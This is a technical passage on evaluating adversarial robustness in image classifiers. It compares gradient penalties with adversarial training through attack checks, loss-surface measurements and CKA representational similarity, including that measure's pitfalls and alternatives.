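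Chan and colleagues' penalty failed for a different reason. Auto-PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss was enough to reduce the network's accuracy to 2.06%, so the gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples and the original attack was too weak. The penalty does not directly limit the size of the Jacobian. Croce and Hein retrained this network from the published code, so part of the 15-point change could come from differences between the original and retrained networks.

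The local linearity penalty and early-stopped adversarial training have very close robust accuracies, 52.84% and 53.42%, and their clean accuracies differ by less than a point. This is encouraging for the penalty, but the architectures are different, and training with the penalty also involves searching for perturbed inputs. None of the networks in the table was trained with a plain penalty on the size of the input gradient at clean images.

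### Checks on a clean-image gradient penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an explicit penalty on ImageNet. They ran several checks beyond AutoAttack on the Swin Transformer trained with the penalty, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Attack on the penalised network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |
| AutoAttack with its gradient attacks run for 200 iterations instead of 100 | 0.02 points lower |
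| AutoAttack with two extra untargeted attacks | 0.08 points lower |
| 100-step PGD | 54% |
| 100-step PGD images made for the adversarially trained network | 63.59% |
| 100-step PGD using the ℓ2 gradient direction | 65% |

The second row suggests that the gradient attacks had converged. If the test set again had 5,000 images, 0.02 points is one image. The two extra attacks took more than five times as much computation as standard AutoAttack and succeeded on only about four more images.

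The transfer attack, in the fifth row, is another check for masking. It uses one network's gradients to make adversarial images, then tests them on another network. If the second network's own gradients mislead attacks, these images might fool it more often than a direct attack does. Here the direct attack was almost 10 points stronger. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, as it should.

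However, the transfer test used only one source network. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend at least three, some similar to the target and some dissimilar. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same images. They suggest scores of at least 0.55 for similar networks and at most 0.35 for dissimilar ones. These thresholds come from measurements on convolutional networks and may not suit a Swin Transformer, but using several source networks is sensible for any architecture.

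### The drop from PGD to AutoAttack

Comparing how much each training method's accuracy drops from PGD to AutoAttack can reveal extra masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested it at 8/255. Their PGD attack took 50 steps from each of five random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.38% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.05 |
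| Gradient penalty | 77.74% | 46.66% | 39.60% | 7.06 |
| Adversarial | 69.81% | 48.85% | 42.05% | 6.80 |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the penalised network's accuracy by only 0.26 points more than the adversarially trained network's. That is 26 images if the evaluation covered the whole test set, and the difference could easily be chance. Adversarial training leads by 2.2 points under PGD and 2.5 under AutoAttack, so the stronger attack hardly changes the comparison. By contrast, the drop for Brooks and colleagues' margin penalty was 49 points.

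The two networks could show equal drops even if one or both mask their gradients. Both could mask them equally, or one could mask them in a way that AutoAttack also misses. Both drops are also fairly large, so PGD alone would have given a poor estimate of either network's robustness. The size of a drop also depends on PGD's settings, so the comparison is valid only if PGD uses the same loss, steps and restarts for both networks.

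The two methods still cannot be compared directly because their clean accuracy differs by 8 points. The adversarial training budget is listed as 4 but may have been 8. The text accompanying the results describes the experiment as using 8/255, and the published training settings do not cover CIFAR-10, so they cannot resolve the discrepancy.

The low clean accuracy fits a budget of 8/255 better, since smaller budgets usually reduce it less. The penalty's strength is just as uncertain. It uses the same weights as the main Swin experiment, so its first-order equivalent budget is 6/255 or 12/255, depending on whether the ε in the penalty was 4/255 or 8/255. The experiment is therefore more useful as a check for masking than as a comparison of the two methods at equal strength.

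### What AutoAttack can't settle

Like any attack, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be loose. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 tries and ten restarts on the k-winners-take-all network, robust accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half of the 18.50% measured with AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's fixed mix of attacks can also be improved. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically built two ensembles, one of ℓ∞ attacks and one of ℓ2 attacks. Their method repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of iterations breaks the most additional images per iteration. They built each ensemble on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, then applied it unchanged to 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On 29 of these defences, their attacks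 found a lower robust accuracy than any known attack had. RobustBench lists the best known attack's result beside AutoAttack's, and a comparison of two methods should report both.

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, did poorly on the network with the Jacobian penalty, so some researchers are too optimistic in treating AutoAttack as enough protection against masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, cites Square Attack as one reason that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate its results.

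AutoAttack remains the standard tool on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's adversarial images are easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution. Detection matters little here, because neither method tries to detect attacks. The sensitivity to resolution is a good reason not to compare a penalty tested on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training tested on ImageNet.

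*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) advises against using off-the-shelf attack code without validating it. An experimenter should at least run the same version of the attack code on both networks and check that it reproduces a published result for a publicly available network.

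*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist: diverse attacks, evidence that they have converged, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack provides diverse attacks and some automatic convergence checks. But its settings do not depend on the defence, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack.

### An adaptive attack on a gradient penalty

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works, changing any part of the attack that the defence might interfere with. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later tests showed to be ineffective. A single paper often breaks many defences. Athalye and colleagues broke eight in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020.

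Adaptive attacks also guard against tuning the penalty weight to AutoAttack. A researcher who chooses the weight with the best AutoAttack result may unintentionally pick a network with a kind of masking that AutoAttack misses. An attack designed after training avoids this problem because it was not used to choose the weight.

A gradient penalty makes the cross-entropy loss flat at the clean image. An attack aimed at it could make three changes:

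- **Attack a different loss.** The difference between class scores can still change quickly when the cross-entropy gradient is small.
- **Start away from the clean image.** The penalty limits the gradient only at that image, so an attack could begin from many points near the edge of the budget. It could also start from images that fool the adversarially trained network.
- **Measure the slope over a distance.** Comparing the scores at two well-separated points can reveal a drop that the gradient at one point misses.

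The curve from the previous section, which has a small slope at the image and an error nearby, shows how the third change helps. The correct class's lead is 1 at the clean image, 0.8 at −0.1 and −0.54 at +0.1. An attack that follows the gradient at the image moves left and fails, but comparing the lead at the two ends of the range reveals the error on the right.

Doing this for every pixel value would take 6,144 evaluations per step on CIFAR-10 and about 300,000 on ImageNet. Averaging the gradients at many random points within the perturbation budget takes less computation.

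Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack already covers the adaptive case, because their penalty acts on the cross-entropy loss and AutoAttack includes attacks that don't use it. This addresses attacks that change the loss, but their reported checks on the Swin Transformer do not include many random starts or slopes measured over a distance. Those attacks could matter because the gradient grows faster along the attack path in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The 51.58% robust accuracy could therefore still fall, although the transfer and convergence checks make a large drop unlikely.

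### Giving both methods the same attack effort

Attacking one network harder than the other can determine which one appears more robust. Qin and colleagues tested two versions of a large WideResNet, both with a smooth activation, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Weak 20-step attack | Strong untargeted attack | Attack on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
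| Local linearity penalty | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| Lead of adversarial training, in points | 1.50 | 0.31 | −3.02 |

If an experimenter used the strongest attack only on the penalised network and the untargeted attack on the adversarially trained one, adversarial training would appear to lead by 2.5 points. If the attacks were swapped, the penalty would appear to lead by 5.2 points. Researchers can easily test the methods unequally by accident, because they have more reason to doubt an unfamiliar penalty, or to tune attacks against a competitor's method.

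The simplest rule is to run every attack on both networks, including any attack designed for only one of them. The attacks should use the same losses, restarts and number of gradient evaluations on both, and an image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Transfer attacks should test each network on adversarial examples made against the other. If more iterations still lower one network's accuracy after the other's has levelled off, the experimenter should continue the attack on both.

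The extra checks in the 2024 study do not meet this standard. For example, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the expanded AutoAttack only on their main penalised network. It lowered that network's accuracy by 0.08 points, so the imbalance has almost no effect on a gap of more than 4 points. A similar imbalance could matter if the gap were smaller.

Equal effort is harder to define for adaptive attacks, which depend on the skill and time of whoever designs them. AI agents could make that effort easier to measure. In Carlini and colleagues' benchmark, an agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to produce images that fool the defence. The benchmark includes 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course.

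Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) first reported that the best agents broke 21% of the research defences and 75% of the course exercises. In the conference version, they report 37% and 87% for a combination of agents. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the research defences, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. These models are more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better. Some of the tested code may not use a defence's best settings, so breaking an implementation does not always refute the method. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have written algorithms for attacking language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones.

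To compare a penalty with adversarial training, an experimenter could give the same agent the same instructions, computing time and number of attempts against each network, then run every attack it writes on both. The agent may be better at attacking adversarial training, since the literature on it is larger, so the comparison would still not be perfectly even. But other researchers could repeat the test, which is difficult when the attack depends on one expert's judgement.

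## Measuring loss surfaces and learned representations, including CKA

Robust accuracy shows how often attacks succeed against a network, but two networks with similar robust accuracy may resist attacks in different ways. Researchers look for these differences by comparing the shape of the loss around each image and the activations inside the networks.

### Slope and curvature at clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss surfaces of their ImageNet Swin Transformers. On these models, adversarial training leads the gradient penalty by about 4.5 points at 4/255. For 3,200 validation images, they computed the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient and the spectral norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The spectral norm is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Dividing it by the gradient norm gives the normalized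 curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes relative to its size. The table gives averages and standard deviations across images.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 ± 93.8 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 ± 0.67 | 0.79 ± 3.25 | 2.15 ± 1.72 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 ± 0.44 | 0.75 ± 1.71 | 2.17 ± 1.83 |

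The two robust networks have almost identical averages, and the difference of 0.02 in normalized curvature is only about half its standard error. The networks happen to be matched on average gradient size as well as on clean accuracy, so a steeper average slope at the clean images can't explain the gap in robust accuracy.

The penalised network's gradients, however, vary more from image to image. The averages and standard deviations give a mean squared gradient norm of about 0.55 for the penalised network and 0.29 for the adversarially trained one. Two networks matched on average gradient norm can therefore differ by almost a factor of two in the mean squared norm, which Ross and Doshi-Velez penalise.

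An average also mixes images the network gets right with images it gets wrong. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues split the ℓ1 gradient norm this way for a publicly available, adversarially trained Swin Transformer. It averaged 10.96 on images that withstood ten-step PGD and 75.90 on the rest. The rest made up 41% of the images but contributed 83% of the overall average of 37.42. Matching two networks on average gradient size therefore mostly matches them on images where they already fail. It would be better to match the averages on images that both networks classify correctly, or to compare the whole distributions.

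Equal curvature at the clean image is also weak evidence that two models have similar loss surfaces at the edge of the attack budget. On a 0–1 pixel scale, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 on an ImageNet image. If a normalized curvature of 2.15 held over that distance, the gradient could change by up to 13 times its original size. The actual change depends on the direction of the attack, so it has to be measured.

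### How the surfaces differ away from clean images

One such measurement is the local linearity error. For each image, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues pick two random points within 4/255 of it and a random position on the line between them. They then square the difference between the loss at that position and the value expected if the loss changed linearly from one point to the other.

This measure can detect that the loss is nonlinear near an image even when the slope at the image is small, as on the one-dimensional curve from the section on hidden gradients. If the loss is minus the correct class's lead, it is −0.8 at an offset of −0.1 from the clean image and 0.54 at +0.1. A straight line between those points gives −0.13 at the clean image, but the actual loss there is −1, so the squared error is 0.76.

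On 10,000 validation images, the average error was 0.0000186 for the penalised Swin Transformer, 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one and 0.00355 for the ordinary one. The penalised network's error was 2.3 times the adversarially trained network's, a difference of about six standard errors. A few images had very large errors, but averaging the logarithms of the errors, which reduces the influence of those images, still gives a ratio of about 1.7.

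Taking square roots gives typical errors in the loss of about 0.004 and 0.003, which are too small to explain many wrong labels. Random points mostly miss the directions an attack would use, so the measurement shows that the surfaces differ but probably understates how much.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore also attacked 1,000 images with five-step PGD at 4/255, separately for each network, and measured the loss, gradient and curvature at points on the straight line from each clean image to its attacked version. The adversarially trained network has the higher loss very close to the clean image, but further along the line the penalised network's loss is higher. The penalised network's normalized curvature also rises sharply just outside the clean image, which is why its gradient grows faster along this path.

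This fits the gap in robust accuracy, which widens as the attack budget grows. Five-step PGD is a weak attack, and the curvature estimates along the path used only two rounds of the power method, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. But the loss, gradient and curvature measurements all support the same conclusion.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to clean examples. They made these measurements on validation images, so the network can't simply have memorised its training images. More likely, it has learned to be flat at unaltered photographs in general but is less flat a short distance away.

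Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the penalty away from the clean images by fine-tuning the penalised network for ten epochs with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 4/255) added to its inputs. Robust accuracy rose only from 51.66% to 52.04%. They also applied the penalty to attacked images and reached 56.49%, slightly more than the 56.12% from adversarial training. However, that run fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for a single epoch, so the network had nearly all of its robustness before the run began. Starting from the penalised network instead would show whether a penalty on attacked images can close the gap with adversarial training.

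### Misclassified images, colour channels and edges

The two methods also produce different gradients on misclassified images. In the adversarially trained Swin Transformer, the distribution of ℓ1 gradient norms has two peaks, and misclassified clean images cluster around the higher one. A network trained with the heavier penalty weight of 1.4 has no second peak, and many more of its misclassified images have small gradients.

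The penalty may be partly wasted on images that the network already misclassifies. These images cannot count towards robust accuracy, so flattening the loss around them does not directly help. Doing so still lowers the penalty, though, and lowers it most where the loss is steep. Nobody has tested whether leaving misclassified images out of the penalty would improve robustness.

Across 1,000 images, the adversarially trained network had more gradient entries very close to zero than the same heavier-penalty network, almost all of them in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues speculate that this is related to the special role of green in digital cameras, whose sensors usually sample it more densely than red or blue. When they doubled the penalty on the green channel, robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38% and clean accuracy from 77.74% to 77.38%. The difference in green therefore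 looks more like a by-product of adversarial training than a cause of its advantage, though doubling the penalty might not reproduce the pattern of near-zero entries.

The original penalised network and the adversarially trained one are almost indistinguishable in how closely their input gradients follow image edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the input gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary network, 0.568 for the penalised one and 0.569 for the adversarially trained one. Both robust networks are most sensitive along edges, whereas the ordinary one is most sensitive in flat regions. Edge alignment therefore can't account for the difference between the two robust networks.

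### Singular values and linearity in matched CIFAR-10 networks

Roth and colleagues made similar measurements on CIFAR-10 networks matched on clean accuracy, but for the activations in the last hidden layer rather than the loss. The singular values of that layer's Jacobian show how strongly a small change to the image can move those activations in different directions.

The Jacobian was estimated by holding every ReLU in its current on or off state, feeding in many slightly altered copies of an image, and fitting a linear model to the resulting activations. For 200 test images and their attacked versions, both adversarial training and the data-dependent spectral penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values. The global spectral penalty, which had given little robustness, left them almost unchanged. Adversarial perturbations pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular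 values, so reducing those values weakens the changes that attacks rely on.

Roth and colleagues then moved away from each image, in random directions and along an attack, and measured how far the activations deviated from the linear prediction. Networks trained with either successful method stayed nearly linear up to about the full training budget. Their largest singular value also stayed low over that distance, while the ordinary network's grew quickly.

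Activation patterns (which ReLUs are on or off) changed less around test images after either kind of robust training. Neither method made a difference around random inputs that did not resemble photographs, so both had changed the network mainly around real images.

Unlike the Swin penalty, Roth and colleagues' penalty seems to match adversarial training away from the clean images too. This is probably because it evaluates the network a full attack budget away, so it can detect and discourage bending there. The two experiments don't prove this explanation, because they differ in dataset, architecture and penalty. Roth and colleagues also present these results in plots, where a difference as small as the one in the Swin networks' linearity error would be easy to miss.

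### What linear CKA measures

Loss surfaces show how a network responds to small changes in one image. CKA, the similarity score mentioned in the previous section, instead compares how two networks arrange a whole set of images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks' internal layers. The usual linear version works as follows:

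1. Pass the same images through both networks and record the activations of one layer from each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each unit.
2. Subtract the mean from every column.
3. Compute CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.

CKA measures how similar each network's representations are for every pair of images, then compares the two sets of similarities. The layers being compared can therefore have different numbers of units.

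Suppose each layer has a single unit, and its activations for four images are (1, 1, −1, −1) in one network and (2, 1, −1, −2) in the other. Both sets of activations already have a mean of zero. Multiplying them image by image and adding gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, and the sums of squares are 4 and 10. CKA is therefore 6²/(4 × 10) = 0.9. With one unit per layer, CKA is the squared correlation.

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, reordering its units, or multiplying all the activations by the same constant does not change CKA. This is useful because two networks can represent the same information with their units in a different order. Stretching the activations more in one direction than another does change the score.

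Older measures based on canonical correlation also ignore stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all layers with at least as many independent directions as there are images. They also trained ten CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting points and tested whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the measures based on canonical correlation.

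### What CKA has shown about adversarially trained networks

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. The two kinds of network had very dissimilar activations on clean images, even with the same architecture.

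CKA comparisons of layers within each network show that an ordinary network has blocks of similar layers that differ from the layers outside them. After adversarial training, this structure largely disappears and even distant layers resemble one another. The effect grows with the perturbation budget used in training, so CKA similarity depends on the strength of the training as well as the method.

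Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with networks trained against attacks based on JPEG compression. Changing the strength of only one attack altered the pattern of similarity between the networks, but changing both together largely preserved it. Low CKA between a penalised network and an adversarially trained one could therefore arise because one of them was trained at a higher strength.

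Matching the attack norm may matter less, because networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were about as similar to each other as networks trained against the same attack.

CKA can also compare a network's activations on clean images with its activations on attacked versions of those images. In ordinary networks, this similarity fell almost to zero by the final layer, although up to the first third of the layers barely changed. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. The later layers were also less stable during training and changed substantially once robust overfitting began, so their CKA scores can depend on the checkpoint used.

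Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. They proposed that robustness pushes networks towards a universal set of representations. If that is right, we should expect a high CKA between a penalised network and an adversarially trained one simply because both are robust.

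*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this claim on three datasets, using four similarity measures and networks trained at several ℓ2 budgets. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CKA and two of the other measures showed no significant trend on ordinary images. A finding about similarity on one dataset may therefore not hold on another, even with the same measure and training method.

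The networks' predictions agreed less often as robustness rose, even on ImageNet, where their activations became more similar. Robust networks make more errors, which limits how often they can agree, but agreement was well below that limit. On three of the four measures, activations were slightly more similar for images on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, which turns activations into class scores. When they replaced that layer and trained only the new one for 30 epochs, most pairs of networks agreed more often, although clean accuracy fell. Two networks can therefore represent images similarly but use those representations differently.

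Two networks matched on clean accuracy can still label many images differently. The two Swin Transformers, with clean accuracies of 77.78% and 77.20%, could give the same label to as many as 99.4% of images or as few as 55%. Measuring their agreement would require no new training and would usefully complement CKA.

### Why a high score can mislead

CKA gives by far the most weight to the strongest directions in the activations. Suppose two networks each have two units and see four images. The first unit's activations are (10, 10, −10, −10) in both networks. The second unit's are (1, −1, 1, −1) in one network and (1, −1, −1, 1) in the other, and these two patterns are uncorrelated.

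The shared direction is ten times as strong, so it has 100 times the variance and 10,000 times the weight in the score. CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Yet if each network's final layer used only the second unit, the networks would disagree on half the images.

Real networks often have a few dominant directions in their activations. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten directions in their last hidden layer, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA in that layer may therefore mainly reflect that both networks separate the classes. Subtracting each class's average activation before computing CKA would show whether the networks also arrange images similarly within a class.

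Cianfarani and colleagues cite a finding by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, that CKA can miss the removal of weak directions even when this strongly affects accuracy. Cianfarani and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their own use of CKA, and they got similar results with other measures. But this limitation is a serious concern when comparing two robust networks that may differ only in small ways.

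A single unusual image can have the same effect as a dominant direction. Suppose two units have unrelated activations of about ±1 on 999 images, but both have an activation of 100 on one more image. CKA is then about 0.83, and removing that image brings it close to zero. Klabunde and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and co-authors showing that a few images can dominate CKA in practice. An experimenter can check for this by removing the images with the largest activations and recomputing CKA. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) instead adds artificial outliers to one copy of a trained network's activations and compares that copy with the original.

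Using too few images inflates CKA. For two layers of p units with unrelated random activations, the standard formula gives an average CKA of roughly p/(n + p) on n images. With 1,024 units, this is 0.91 for 100 images, 0.51 for 1,000 and 0.09 for 10,000. Real activations are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still make two different networks look alike. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased way to estimate the quantities in the formula. Cianfarani and colleagues used a batched version of it, with 1,024 images per batch and three passes through the data.

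The input images can also make networks look similar. According to Cui and co-authors, as cited by Klabunde and colleagues, the choice of inputs can determine the scores of early layers. If two photographs have nearly identical pixels, almost any early layer will place them close together. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, by Davari and colleagues, describes other cases where CKA gives counterintuitive results.

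### Alternatives to CKA

Because of these faults, a comparison should include at least one measure that works differently. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the choice of the best measure as unsettled, and each alternative is sensitive to different kinds of change.

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Klabunde and colleagues first center both sets of activations and scale them to the same overall size, then convert the resulting distance d into a similarity of (2 − d)/2. The table shows both measures for the examples above.

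| Example | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One unit each, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (2, 1, −1, −2) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Shared strong direction, unrelated weak direction | 0.9999 | 0.93 |
| Completely uncorrelated activations | 0 | 0.29 |

Procrustes gives the weak direction more influence, so the difference in the second row is easier to see. Scores from different measures are not directly comparable, because two layers with nothing in common still score 0.29 on the Procrustes scale, as the last row shows.

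Nearest-neighbour overlap compares local structure. For each image, Klabunde and colleagues find its ten nearest neighbours in each network's activations, then divide the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. If five of the ten are shared, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. A strong direction that only separates two large groups of images has little influence on which images are closest within each group, so the overlap score is more sensitive to the weak directions that have little effect on CKA. Nearest-neighbour overlap was the only one of their four measures that showed a significant trend with robustness on all three datasets. The fourth measure, representation topology divergence, compares the overall shape of the two sets of activations, but its scores have no fixed scale.

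All of these measures can be misleading when different features occur together. In *a better index of similarity*, a blog post about the 2022 paper, Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the networks respond to the same images and CKA is high, even though the networks rely on different features.

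Jones and colleagues build images that contain only the features one network uses. They start with an image from another class, such as a toucan, and alter it by gradient descent until the network's activations match those for a cat. If the network recognizes cats by their tails, this should produce a toucan with a cat's tail. A network that recognizes cats by their ears would not respond to that image as a cat, which would show that the two networks use different features.

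CKA averaged 0.67 across pairs of nine architectures on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it was much lower on these model-specific inverted images. Klabunde and colleagues' most consistent result was that similarity on inverted images rose with robustness on all three datasets.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently proposed the same kind of test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with two random seeds each, using both ordinary and adversarial training. Similarity was high between ResNets trained in the same way, but lower between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Tests with inverted images can therefore distinguish at least these two training methods, so they are promising for comparing a penalty with adversarial training.

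The test has to run in both directions because the result may depend on which network the images were built for. The experimenter should also check that each inversion succeeded. Inversion relies on gradients, so if a network's gradients are misleading, the search may stop before its activations match the target. A low similarity score would then reflect a failed search instead of a difference in features.

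### Controls for comparing a penalty with adversarial training

None of these similarity studies compares a penalised network with an adversarially trained one at matched strength. Cianfarani et al., Jones et al. and Klabunde et al. all studied networks made robust by training on attacked images. Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. and Roth et al. trained suitable pairs, but reported measurements of loss surfaces, Jacobians and activation patterns, not CKA.

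In such a study, a CKA of 0.85 between the two networks would be hard to interpret without a ceiling and a floor. The realistic ceiling is the similarity between two networks trained by the same method with different random seeds, since these also differ. The similarity of each robust network to an ordinary one provides a floor. If same-method pairs averaged 0.90 and pairs with an ordinary network averaged 0.40, a score of 0.85 would be nine-tenths of the way from floor to ceiling. If those averages were 0.98 and 0.80, it would be less than a third of the way.

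Estimating the ceiling requires several networks per method. Five penalised and five adversarially trained networks give 20 same-method pairs and 25 mixed pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each network appears in nine of them. A permutation test accounts for this by dividing the ten networks into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and checking how often the mixed pairs look at least as different as they do under the true grouping. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008. With three networks per method it is 0.1, so no result could be significant at the usual 5% level.

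Training that many Swin Transformers would be slow. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed about a week on eight GPUs for each full run, even when they started from a pre-trained network. Smaller networks on CIFAR-10 would be more practical, but Klabunde and colleagues' results suggest that findings from them might not carry over to ImageNet.

The two Swin Transformers might also look alike simply because they started from the same pre-trained weights and neither moved far from them. To check this, an experimenter should measure how similar each network is to its starting point and repeat the comparison with separately pre-trained networks. The ordinary networks used as a floor should also start from the same pre-trained weights and receive the same amount of further training.

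The comparison should report a score for each layer. Early layers may look similar whatever the training method, and Kornblith and colleagues found similar early layers even in networks trained on different datasets. The final layers may also look similar because they separate the same classes. A score from a single layer could therefore miss a difference in the middle of the network, and an average over all layers could hide it.

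Comparing activations also requires both clean and attacked images, because the Swin loss surfaces match closely at clean images but separate along the attack path, and activations might do the same. Each network should process three sets of images: clean images, images attacked using the penalised network and images attacked using the adversarially trained network. Using only one network's attacked images could exaggerate the difference, because they are designed to disrupt that network's activations.

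Attack transfer is a further check on similarity. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that adversarial examples transfer more easily between more similar vision models. In the Swin pair, PGD images made for the adversarially trained network lowered the penalised network's accuracy by about 14 points. To judge whether that drop is large, we would need the same figure for two penalised networks with different seeds.

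The experimenter should also include adversarially trained networks at neighbouring budgets, such as 3/255 and 5/255 for a main comparison at 4/255. If the penalised network is as similar to the 4/255 network as the 3/255 network is, the choice of method changes the representation, by that measure, no more than a small change in training strength does. If the penalised network is clearly less similar than both neighbours, a small mismatch in strength is unlikely to explain the difference.
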